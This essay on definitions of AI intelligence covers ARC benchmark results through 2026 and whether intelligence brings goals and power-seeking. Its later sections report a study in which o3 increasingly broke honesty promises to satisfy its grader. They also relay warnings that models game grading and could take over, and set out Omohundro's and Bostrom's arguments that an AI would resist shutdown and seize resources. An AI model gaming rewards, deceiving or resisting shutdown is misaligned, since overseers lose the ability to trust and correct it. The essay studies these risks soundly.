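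The forecaster can be used to cause harm, even though it looks safest because it takes no actions itself. A person who wanted to cause a blackout could ask it how likely each of a thousand plans was to succeed, then carry out the best one. A short program could do the same automatically, without any change to the forecaster, by supplying the reward and the search that AIXI adds to a predictor.

The trading program could cause a blackout by holding back electricity to raise prices, even if it couldn't predict that hospitals would lose power. The damage might be severe, but the market's operators could stop it by changing a rule the program relies on. The fast learner could do little harm on the day of its safety test, but perhaps a great deal a week later.

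None of the three specialists fits the threat model in which an AI escapes human control, because escaping takes some ability to predict what people will do, act on that prediction, and adapt when they change their security measures. A system that came second on every definition could therefore be more dangerous than any of them.

The choice of definition matters less in practice if the three quantities rise together in real systems. The definitions will then usually rank those systems in the same order, and a falling log loss will be a fairly reliable warning of more capable agents and faster learners. If the quantities don't rise together, anyone assessing a threat will have to measure each separately.

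## Does scaling up training raise intelligence on every definition?

AI developers have in effect tested whether prediction, goal achievement and learning speed rise together, because for years they trained larger models on more data with more computing power. People on both sides of the dispute had said beforehand what they expected.

Supporters of scaling expected that as a model got better at predicting text, it would also get better at everything else, including solving problems unlike any in its training data. Chollet expected scale to improve "crystallized" intelligence, the use of what a system has already learned, but to do little for "fluid" intelligence, the ability to work out something unfamiliar. Both sides could test their predictions on the ARC puzzles he released in 2019, because larger models would solve more of them if scale produced fluid intelligence.

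### How log loss falls as computing power grows

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the log losses of models of different sizes. A common form is:

L = L∞ + a × C^(−b)

- L is the model's log loss, in bits per word fragment.
- C is the computing power that went into training it.
- L∞ is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited computing power because text is partly unpredictable.
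- a and b are constants that researchers estimate from the data. The term a × C^(−b) is the reducible loss, the part that more training can remove.

If b is 0.05, ten times the computing power cuts the reducible loss by about 11%, because 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. Halving that loss takes 2²⁰ (about a million) times the computing power.

The total loss falls even more slowly. If a model has a loss of 2.6 bits and the floor is 2.4, the reducible loss is 0.2. Each tenfold increase in computing power then lowers the total by a little less than the one before. The first three lower it by about 0.022, 0.019 and 0.017 bits, to about 2.542.

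Altman's claim that intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources implies equal gains from each tenfold increase. Over a few such increases, this formula is hard to tell apart from the scaling law for loss, but in the long run they conflict, because a logarithm grows without limit while the loss can never go below its floor. Measuring intelligence as the logarithm of the reducible loss (the part above the floor) would reconcile them, since that logarithm changes by the same amount with each tenfold increase. But the data give no reason to prefer that scale over another, which was Brock's objection to treating intelligence as a quantity. Altman also counts the resources used to run a model, not only those used to train it, and much of the later progress on ARC came from running models for longer.

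If intelligence is defined as prediction, scaling up training raises it almost automatically, because pretraining minimises prediction error. Showing that scaling also raises intelligence under the other two definitions requires separate evidence.

### Better prediction and better test scores

The best early evidence came from *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang et al., 2024), which covered about 30 openly available language models and 12 benchmarks of knowledge, programming and mathematics. For each field, the paper compared a model's average score with the number of bits it needed to encode text from that field. Models that needed fewer bits scored higher, and the relationship was close to linear, with a correlation of about −0.95.

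This was strong evidence that prediction and performance rose together in the models of that period, even though they came from different organisations and had different designs. It was weak evidence about learning speed, because a model can do well on a chemistry exam by having read a lot of chemistry, and the same reading helps it predict chemistry papers. Huang and colleagues used the average benchmark score as a stand-in for intelligence, which Chollet rejects.

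### The ARC record from 2019 to 2026

For five years, results on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles supported Chollet's view. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the winning program in a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the test puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports scores of 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 and 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. Scaling greatly expanded what language models could do in those four years but raised this score by only five points.

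In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% in a run with 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI had trained o3 to write out long private reasoning before it answered. ARC Prize wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3". *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of the higher score at $4,500 per puzzle, and reports that about a year later GPT-5.2 reached 90.5% for about $12 per puzzle.

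ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the coloured grids but required several steps of reasoning. People needed about 300 seconds per puzzle, ten times as long as before. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reported that o3 scored 3% on the new puzzles that May, which suggested that its success on the older ones had been narrow. But by February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6%.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions, restarted the cycle on 25 March 2026. The table gives scores on the games that ARC Prize has not made public. One column is for the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes a model writes, and the other is for a harness that also preserves the model's private reasoning.

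| Date | Model | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

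The December rows are dated by the month of the report, Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*, not the month of the test. Faisal also describes the annual contest's results, which ARC Prize released on 4 December. Entrants must run their systems offline on limited hardware. Four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner. The best entry on ARC-AGI-3 scored 72.56%.

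These results undercut one of the main arguments against scaling. Vahdati and colleagues had found that scores fell by a factor of two to three from ARC-AGI-1 to the harder ARC-AGI-2, whatever method a system used, and took this as a sign of fundamental limits in combining simple rules into complex ones. They noted that systems on contest hardware reached only 16–24%. Ten months later, contest entries scored about as well on ARC-AGI-2 as frontier models had on ARC-AGI-1.

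### How models failed before they succeeded

The early failures on ARC-AGI-3 are relevant to the link between prediction and learning. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports on a review of 160 replays that included the models' reasoning. In one game, Opus 4.7 identified that one key turned a container and another poured paint from it, but never worked out that it should turn the container and then pour to copy the target picture. In another game, it won the first level in 37 actions while wrongly assuming that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects around, but the model kept clicking on targets because that had seemed to work.

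According to ARC Prize, Opus 4.7 compressed what it saw into a confident but wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 had trouble compressing it at all and produced the right idea among many others without settling on it.

By contrast, ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra kept dense notes in a shorthand it made up as it played. One note recorded the level, how far a hub had turned and the lengths of several rods, and others listed the moves to make, in order. The model had reduced a screen of 4,096 coloured cells to a few symbols that were enough to plan with.

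This fits the prediction definition well, since understanding a game amounted to finding a short description of it. But the model had to find that description during play. GPT-5.5 had learned to compress an enormous amount of text and still scored 0.43%, so a low log loss on internet text evidently doesn't guarantee that a model can quickly reach a low log loss on something new.

### The dispute over harnesses

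In July 2026 OpenAI objected that the official test understated its model's ability. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) points out that GPT-5.6 Sol had finished Pokémon FireRed and helped settle old mathematical problems, yet scored 7.8% on simple two-dimensional games.

OpenAI traced much of the trouble to the harness, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. Each turn, the model had to work out the game again from a list of moves and its own brief notes. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

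OpenAI changed two settings. One kept the model's reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called compaction, summarised old material instead of deleting it. The model's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the same games.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepted OpenAI's main point. He ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that any customer can switch on, if testers report them and the cost. The headline comparison was less sound because Sol's 38.3% came from the public games and Opus 5's 30.2% came from the harder private ones.

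ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result. The standard harness tests all models under identical conditions, which makes it fairer for comparing companies, and its scores partly reflect how well each model decides what to write down. The "Provider Adapter" lets a model use the memory its developer designed for it. This is arguably the fairer comparison with humans, because the people who played the games could remember their own thoughts.

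With the adapter preserving its memory of the game, GPT-6 Astra scored almost as well with reasoning effort set to "none" (96.7%) as at the maximum (98.6%). With the standard harness, it scored 35.2% and 62.7% at the same two settings. The gain at "none" suggests that an intact record of the game helped at least as much as long reasoning did.

Harnesses that supply a method as well as memory raise scores further. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. With the harness, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.33% to 95.35% without any change to its weights. Retries contributed a little to the gain, because when a game scored below 80, the harness replayed it at a higher reasoning setting and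 kept the better result.

### Did training, memory or hidden experience do it?

Supporters of scaling can argue that bigger training runs eventually produced efficient learning, and their best evidence is the comparison between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. With the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% on the private games and Astra scored 62.7%. With reasoning preserved, Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games, while Astra scored 99.9% on the private ones. Astra did better whether or not reasoning was preserved, so better memory cannot explain the gain, and the newer model must be better at learning the games.

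Astra also learned them with little trial and error. In the run where it used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, it used 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected the number of actions to keep distinguishing people from AI, because even an AI that solved a game might have to explore much more than a person. Instead, it found that frontier models usually played about as efficiently as people once they grasped how a game worked.

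However, it's unclear which kind of scaling was responsible. OpenAI attributes Astra to a combination of pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment work. *ARC-AGI-3* reported in March 2026 that the latest base models, which have had only pretraining, still did poorly on the six-year-old ARC-AGI-1 puzzles when they could not reason before answering. So pretraining alone had not produced fluid intelligence, at least by then.

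It may still have made the later stages possible. Reinforcement learning can only reward successes that occur. A model with a one-in-a-billion chance of solving a problem will almost certainly never succeed in 10,000 attempts, so training has nothing to reinforce. If the chance is one in a thousand, the model will succeed about ten times. The two chances differ by about 20 bits. Spread over a solution of 1,000 word fragments, that is 0.02 bits per fragment, close to the 0.022-bit reduction from ten times the computing power in the scaling example. By this arithmetic, a drop of less than 1% in log loss could decide whether the next stage of training works, although real reductions need not fall evenly on correct solutions.

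Others give most of the credit to memory, tools and method. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry that scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3, on the public leaderboards. It used an openly available language model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, and ran on a single graphics card for ARC-AGI-3. While playing, the agents tested guesses about the rules in short bursts of actions. They saved confirmed rules, failed guesses and useful code in files to consult later. The test games did not change the model's weights, so everything it learned about them was in its working memory and those files.

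Frieder credits many design, inference and training choices rather than any single component. On each test, one of the two selected entries used weights that had been trained further with reinforcement learning, so even this system doesn't separate the effect of the method from the effect of training. It does show that a system can learn quickly without changing its weights, and that a description of the weights alone is a poor guide to how fast the whole system learns.

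A more sceptical reading is that the systems look like efficient learners only because the tests leave out most of what they have already learned. The action count in ARC-AGI-3 doesn't account for prior knowledge. Contest rules have the same gap, since they limit the hardware that runs a system but not the resources used to train it elsewhere. Frieder had to heavily compress a model with 176 billion parameters (adjustable weights) to fit it on the contest machines.

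Small models without pretraining give a rough idea of how much it contributes. Faisal reports that a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard, less than half of Frieder's 87.22%. The two systems differ in many other ways, but broad pretraining probably accounts for a good part of the gap. Even the small systems of 2025 often relied on a lot of training. According to Vahdati and colleagues, that year's contest winners needed hundreds of thousands of synthetic puzzles to reach 24%.

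A run that takes few actions can still use a lot of resources, including money. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. This comparison is a poor guide to future costs, since the price of solving an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle fell so quickly.

Some evidence also suggests that what a model learns on the job may not transfer well to new tasks. *Continual-ARC* (2026) gives models a long stream of puzzles or games and compares each model with a copy whose memory has been wiped. In one set-up, memory reduced spending on material the system had seen before by 37% in an ARC-AGI-2 test and 13% in the equivalent ARC-AGI-3 test, but did not reduce it on new material in either case. A person who has played 50 unfamiliar games is usually better at learning the fifty-first.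 The result covers only one method, but it suggests that learning a game quickly and becoming a better learner are separate abilities.

The adults who tested the games also brought hidden experience, including decades of practice with objects, goals and probably video games, as well as whatever evolution built in. A strict comparison would have to count that experience, but nobody knows how to measure a childhood and a pretraining run in the same units. The sceptical reading is therefore plausible but hard to quantify.

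For some threat models, it doesn't matter how much training an AI needed before it could learn quickly. An AI that can learn the layout of an unfamiliar computer network in fewer steps than a person is no less of a threat to the network's owner because its training used a large part of the internet. The amount of training matters more to forecasts. If fast learning depends on having trained on something similar, it will arrive late in fields with little data and no automatic way of checking answers, such as running a long political campaign, but if it is general, it will arrive in those fields at about the same time as everywhere else.

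The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has long argued that scaling is not enough, takes roughly this position. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he calls the model impressive and sees its shorthand as vindication, because he has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. He thinks the key question is how robust the ability is, and he expects the best results in fields where answers can be checked. He also complains that outsiders know little about how the system works. This lack of information weakens his claim to vindication, because Astra's symbols may have emerged from ordinary large-scale training rather than from the kind of design he recommended.

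In *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, a Quanta Magazine interview published the month before Astra, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues more generally that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition. The harness dispute illustrates the problem, since changing two settings nearly tripled a score that many people had treated as a fact about the model.

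### What each side has had to give up

From GPT-3 to GPT-4o, better text prediction brought almost no progress on ARC, so supporters of scaling have had to give up the simple claim that it is enough. Progress came after developers added reinforcement learning, reasoning before answering and better memory. Altman's version of the claim still holds because he counts the resources used to run a model as part of scale. But "scale" then covers nearly everything a developer can spend money on, so saying that scale worked is less informative.

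They can also take less reassurance from smooth curves than once seemed possible. The best score with the standard harness was 0.5% in March, 30.2% in July and 62.7% in September. No one could have predicted those figures from a formula for log loss, even if the loss itself was falling steadily.

Supporters of the skill-acquisition definition have had to abandon more of their claims. They expected that scaled-up language models would not master unfamiliar games without a new kind of design, and that even if they did, they would still need more actions than humans. Both predictions proved wrong within six months. These results don't refute the definition, but its supporters can no longer cite ARC scores as evidence that current methods produce skill without learning.

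AI systems are also catching up with ARC Prize's tests faster. An AI first scored above 85% on ARC-AGI-1 after about five years, and one came within half a point of 85% on ARC-AGI-2 after 11 months. ARC-AGI-3 lasted less than six months. ARC Prize says openly that its tests are meant to track the remaining gap between AI and people, so replacing them is legitimate. Faisal reports that the next test, due in early 2027, will measure the ability to create new ideas. That is reasonable to measure, but it goes beyond acquiring skills quickly, so a low score would not restore the earlier argument.

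The goal definition is affected least, because it doesn't specify how a system should acquire its abilities. According to Astra's launch page, the model also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, so the gains were not confined to games. But people who use this definition now have to say what they count as the agent. The same weights scored 62.7% or 99.9% depending on the software around them, and safety testers have to choose one set-up. A tester who relied on the official harness in July would have seen GPT-5.6 Sol play badly, while any OpenAI customer could have switched on the two settings that made it play much better.

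## Does intelligence bring goals with it?

GPT-6 Astra won games that nobody had explained to it, but it played them because ARC Prize's testers had given it that task. Whether such a model also has goals of its own matters for threat models about losing control, because a system with no goals has no reason to resist its operators.

On a strict reading of the goal definition, a system without goals is not intelligent, but under the other two definitions it can be. The choice of definition therefore settles whether to call a pure predictor intelligent. Only evidence can show whether training gives models lasting goals, meaning aims they keep pursuing across tasks, even when their instructions don't mention them.

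### Sutton and Patel on next-token prediction

In the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, what people who work on language models are missing. Sutton replied that having a goal is "the essence of intelligence". He cited McCarthy's definition and said that without goals "you're just a behaving system".

Patel answered that language models do have a goal, which is to predict the next token (a word or word fragment). Sutton called this "not a substantive goal", because predicting tokens doesn't influence which tokens arrive. Patel conceded that this goal was not about the outside world, but pointed out that a model had won gold at the International Math Olympiad and seemed to have the goal of getting the problems right. Sutton accepted that a model can have the goal of finding a proof, since people give it one. But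 he thought mathematics was closer to planning than to learning how the physical world works.

They also disagreed about what a token is. Patel saw it as a forecast that the model can check against what comes next. Sutton saw it as something the model says, and argued that without a goal there is no right thing to say. Patel's description fits pretraining, where the text already exists and the model's guess doesn't change it. When the trained model writes, it continues from its own earlier words, so its output is an action with consequences, which fits Sutton's description.

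In a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argued that imitation learning and reinforcement learning (RL) differ only in degree: "Imitation learning is just short horizon RL. The episode is a token long." This is a fair description of the training, but it helps Sutton's case about goals, because training with one-token episodes never rewards a model for giving something up now to gain more later. Patel's practical claim, that imitation gives models a good base for learning from results, is better supported, since the leading models now use both kinds of training. Sutton sounds less dismissive in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, where he says that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence.

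A reader commenting on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* says that McCarthy's definition does not require the goals to be the system's own, since "An intelligent servant is quite conceivable". This seems right, because a servant can be brilliant at achieving whatever its employer asks without having goals of its own. The point weakens the inference from a goal-based definition of intelligence to danger.

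### The case for intelligence without goals

In the essay *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus argues that a base model is a simulator rather than an agent or a tool. It can produce characters with goals it doesn't share, much as the laws of physics govern both a saint and a murderer. A base model shown the opening moves of a chess game should continue with strong moves if the players are grandmasters and with blunders if they are beginners, whereas a system that wanted to win would play well in both cases.

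This is a good account of models that have had only pretraining. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes language models before reinforcement learning as "dynamical systems, but not optimizers". This account is a weaker guide to the products people use, because developers further train the model to play one character, a helpful assistant, and reward that character for getting results.

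Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues that society could have superhuman AI in every field without building a single superhuman agent. Drexler calls this "comprehensive AI services". To design a hospital, for instance, one system might propose plans, another check whether the building would stand up, and another estimate the cost, while people choose between the plans. Each system does a limited job with a limited budget and then stops. Drexler says such services could also do AI research. He argues that very general ability does not require an agent, not that agents are impossible. But the arrangement depends on people controlling how the services are connected. If a company links them together and lets them run without supervision, the whole may behave like an agent even if no part does.

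In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a system designed to have no goals. Their "Scientist AI" has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data and estimates how probable each one is. A separate inference machine answers questions by using those theories to estimate the probability of an answer.

Suppose fish are dying in a lake. The world model gives a 70% probability to the theory that fertiliser is killing them and 30% to the theory that a disease is. Someone asks whether the fish would recover within a year if the farms stopped using fertiliser. Recovery has an 80% chance under the first theory and 10% under the second, so the answer is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 59%. Neither the world model nor the part that calculates the answer prefers live fish to dead ones. Keeping the two parts separate also means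 that the theories have to fit the data, whatever answer the person asking wants. The design treats human statements as evidence about what people say, so a fertiliser company's claim that the lake is clean doesn't count as a fact about the lake.

Bengio and colleagues suggest using the system to speed up research and to guard against agents that other people build. It could estimate the chance that an agent's next action will cause serious harm, and software could block the action if the chance is too high. The proposal describes in some detail what a goalless but highly intelligent system might look like, but it does not show that ordinary training produces one.

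### How a predictor could start to act like an agent

Abram Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) imagines a machine whose makers want only accurate forecasts. People act on the forecasts, so the forecasts change the events they describe.

Suppose a machine publishes the probability that a bank will fail this month. If the figure is below 20%, depositors leave their money in the bank and it has a 10% chance of failing. If the figure is 20% or more, they rush to withdraw their money and the bank has a 99% chance of failing. Forecasts of 10% and 99% would therefore both be accurate once people had read them.

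| Published forecast | What depositors do | Actual chance of failure | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Stay | 10% | 0.47 bits |
| 99% | Withdraw | 99% | 0.08 bits |

The second forecast has a much lower log loss because a bank that is almost certain to fail is easier to predict. A machine that chose its forecasts to get the best score would therefore give the second one and ruin the bank, even if it had no dislike of banks. Sutton's objection would not apply to this machine, because its predictions would change the world.

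Whether a real system would do this depends on its training. Pretraining uses text that already exists, so no forecast can improve its score by changing the text. A machine that started at 10% would also stay there if its forecasts were published but training only nudged them towards what happened. Reinforcement learning could discover the 99% forecast by trying out different forecasts and strengthening those that scored best. To prevent this, Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke suggest in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017) keeping a random selection of forecasts secret and training the machine only on those. Depositors who have seen no forecast leave their money in the bank, so 10% would get the best score. But the machine then learns to predict what would happen if nobody read its forecasts.

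A predictor can also behave like an agent because it is predicting one. To continue a con artist's emails accurately, a model has to write what a con artist would write, including the next step of the fraud. Janus accepts this and holds that a predictor can simulate agents with any objective. If the model is connected to software that sends the emails, the victims lose real money whether the goal belonged to the model or to the character it was simulating.

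Companies have commercial reasons to add goals even if prediction alone never produces them. Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems that act will outcompete systems that only advise, because an adviser has to wait for a person and cannot gather its own data. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that developers could use their measure of goal-directedness to train more goal-directed models, but think developers already have plenty of incentive to do so. Turning a predictor into an agent also takes little extra machinery, as AIXI shows in theory and harnesses show in practice. So although intelligence without goals is possible, companies will probably build systems that have them.

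### Do models pursue the goals that people give them?

A model may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't fully use the ability it has. Everitt and colleagues define goal-directedness as the tendency to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result with the model's abilities − random result)

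In one task, a model is given three to five blocks and has to build the tallest tower it can from two of them. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the measurements are noisy. The researchers separately test how accurately the model measures a block when that is its only job, then simulate the towers it would build if it always measured that well. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the simulated ones 17 cm and the model's own 16.5 cm. The model gained 1.5 cm over random towers out of a possible 2 cm, so it scores 0.75. A model that measures inaccurately can still score 1 if it measures as well as it can during the task.

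The tests covered eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. Most of the models were not fully goal-directed. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and continued without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but it still performed well below its ability. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable trait. But these models are now old, and the tests covered only goals stated in the prompt.

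Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied a model's internal representations as well as its behaviour. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, move through grid mazes to a target square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the target in every run. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect it had learned from games that keys are worth having.

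They also trained a second program to reconstruct the model's internal map of the maze from its internal activity. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the reconstructed one. Many of the failures therefore came from an inaccurate map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. The link between the map and the moves is only a correlation so far, because altering the internal activity did not reliably change the moves.

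*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how a model represents a goal. The researchers gave Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B programming tasks with two to four steps and studied its attention heads, the parts of a network that bring in information from earlier in the text. They found 122 heads that carried a description of the next step before the model started writing it. When they copied these heads' output from a Python task into an unfinished C++ program, the model wrote the same step in C++ up to 96% of the time. Because the code for that step differs between the two languages, the heads were evidently carrying what to do rather than the specific code for doing it.

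However, the model kept working out this goal anew by rereading the task and comparing it with what it had written so far, rather than storing the goal. When the researchers made a larger set of 250 heads read a different task description, the model switched to the next step of that task about 94% of the time. A goal of this kind lasts only as long as the text that states it. That is reassuring if people control the text, but less so if a harness lets an agent write its own instructions and keep them for months.

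### Do models have goals of their own?

Language models give consistent answers when researchers ask them to choose between outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether these preferences motivate anything. They ranked outcomes by each of seven models' preferences, and the rankings predicted 94% of further choices. Then they asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, telling them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition.

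Judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer preferred work done for an outcome the model favoured 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. The models could do better, because work they wrote after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of comparisons. They may not have believed in the sponsor, but this probably doesn't fully explain the result, since work done for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons with work done for no cause. A model's stable preference in a questionnaire is therefore weak evidence that it has a goal.

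Models also choose goals differently from people. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August et al., 2026) compared how people and five models, including GPT-5, chose what to learn. People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models either settled on one solution or performed surprisingly badly, and copies of the same model behaved similarly.

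Hägele and colleagues tested whether AI models fail as if they were pursuing a wrong goal. Such a goal would tend to produce the same error repeatedly, so they separated the consistent part of the models' errors, called bias, from the scattered part, called variance. In tests of several models on science questions, programming and safety questions, the share of error due to variance grew as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions but often less so on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

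This counts against the idea that the models tested had one stable hidden goal. It is weaker evidence about newer models, since GPT-6 Astra has pursued a goal consistently through long games. The tasks also had clear right answers, so the models were not trained toward a badly specified goal. Hägele and colleagues worry that such goals would cause most of the errors in more capable models.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied one such wrong target, a high score in training. A model whose goal is to help and a model whose goal is a high score behave identically as long as the automatic grader used in training rewards helpful work. To tell them apart, the researchers made two copies of a partly trained version of OpenAI's o3. They trained one on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's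 leadership preferred honesty, and the other on documents with these preferences reversed. Then they gave both copies a task that was impossible to complete without breaking a promise to be honest.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
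| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. Across 14 programming tests, the model also increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences on trivial coding style. Its response to conflicts between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

This is the clearest sign so far that training can produce a lasting goal. The test instructions did not mention what the grader wanted, so the model's belief about that and its readiness to act on it both came from training. But OpenAI had given these versions no safety training, and the trend was stronger on some tests than others. Højmark and colleagues also say a model may seek reward in one kind of task and not in another. Their method can't show whether the model values the score for its own sake or as a means to something else.

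Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training models on people's ratings, considers this kind of training a serious danger. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Christiano told an audience in Toronto in November that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". It also reports that he and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton warned that training teaches AI to get high scores instead of helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. The warning carries weight partly because Christiano had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and become safe, as Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) notes.

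The o3 results support the first part of this warning, that rewarding high scores can produce a model that pursues them at the expense of what its developers want. They don't show what such a model would do when nobody is grading it, or whether it would try to take control of the grading. A takeover within three years would require much more than a model that breaks promises in programming tasks. For example, the model would need a reason to seek power.

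## Does power-seeking follow from the definition of intelligence?

Even an AI with an ordinary goal could have a reason to seek power. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the computer scientist Omohundro (2009) imagines a robot built only to play chess. The robot can't play chess when it is off, so if it could foresee this, it would try to stop people from turning it off. It would also look for more computers and energy, improve its own program and resist attempts to change its goal. Omohundro warns that without very careful design, the robot would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

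Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. This is a version of the goal definition, and it doesn't mention computers, energy or survival. Concluding that the robot would seek them requires further premises about what it can do and what would help it. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) calls such tendencies "drives" and says they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

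### From any goal to a conflict with people

Bostrom turned this idea into a three-step argument. The first step is the orthogonality thesis, under which a superintelligent system could want only to calculate more digits of pi. The second is instrumental convergence, under which the system would still have reasons to stay in operation, keep its goal, improve its reasoning and technology, and acquire resources. The third is that people use resources that could go towards calculating pi and might try to stop the system, so it would have a reason to get rid of them if it expected to calculate more digits without them.

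An agent with a modest goal may still seek resources. Bostrom considers an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can count them again in case it made a mistake, then build better equipment to check the count. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the agent will keep checking and gathering resources for more checks as long as no other action would serve its goal better.

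Bostrom also lists exceptions. A program that can copy itself has little reason to protect any particular computer, and an agent with reliable expert advisers may not need to become more intelligent. A sea squirt larva even gives up some of its intelligence, digesting part of its own brain after it attaches itself permanently to a rock. An agent with equally powerful rivals, or without easy ways to turn raw materials into something useful, may gain too little from expansion to justify the effort. Whether an agent comes into conflict with people therefore depends on its circumstances as well as its intelligence.

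### Does the argument use "intelligence" in two senses?

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) reduce the argument to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis. They think both are true, but only because "intelligence" means something different in each.

They argue that "intelligence" in the first premise means general intelligence, like a human's but greater. People can reflect on their goals, so someone brought up to believe that the purpose of life was counting grains of sand could come to doubt it. A mind far better than ours at everything should be able to do the same. In the second premise, "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal without questioning it. A chess program has this skill but poses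 no threat, because it evaluates only moves on the board.

Omohundro's chess robot is dangerous only because it considers more than the game, including its power supply and the people who might cut it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that can consider these things would not also consider whether winning at chess is worth it. They imagine a vastly improved Go program that can work out that robbing a bank would let it bribe its opponent, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. According to the argument for catastrophe, the same program never concludes that some things matter more than winning at Go. They find this limit arbitrary and conclude that no single sense of "intelligence" makes both premises true. They accept that badly designed instrumental AI could still do great damage.

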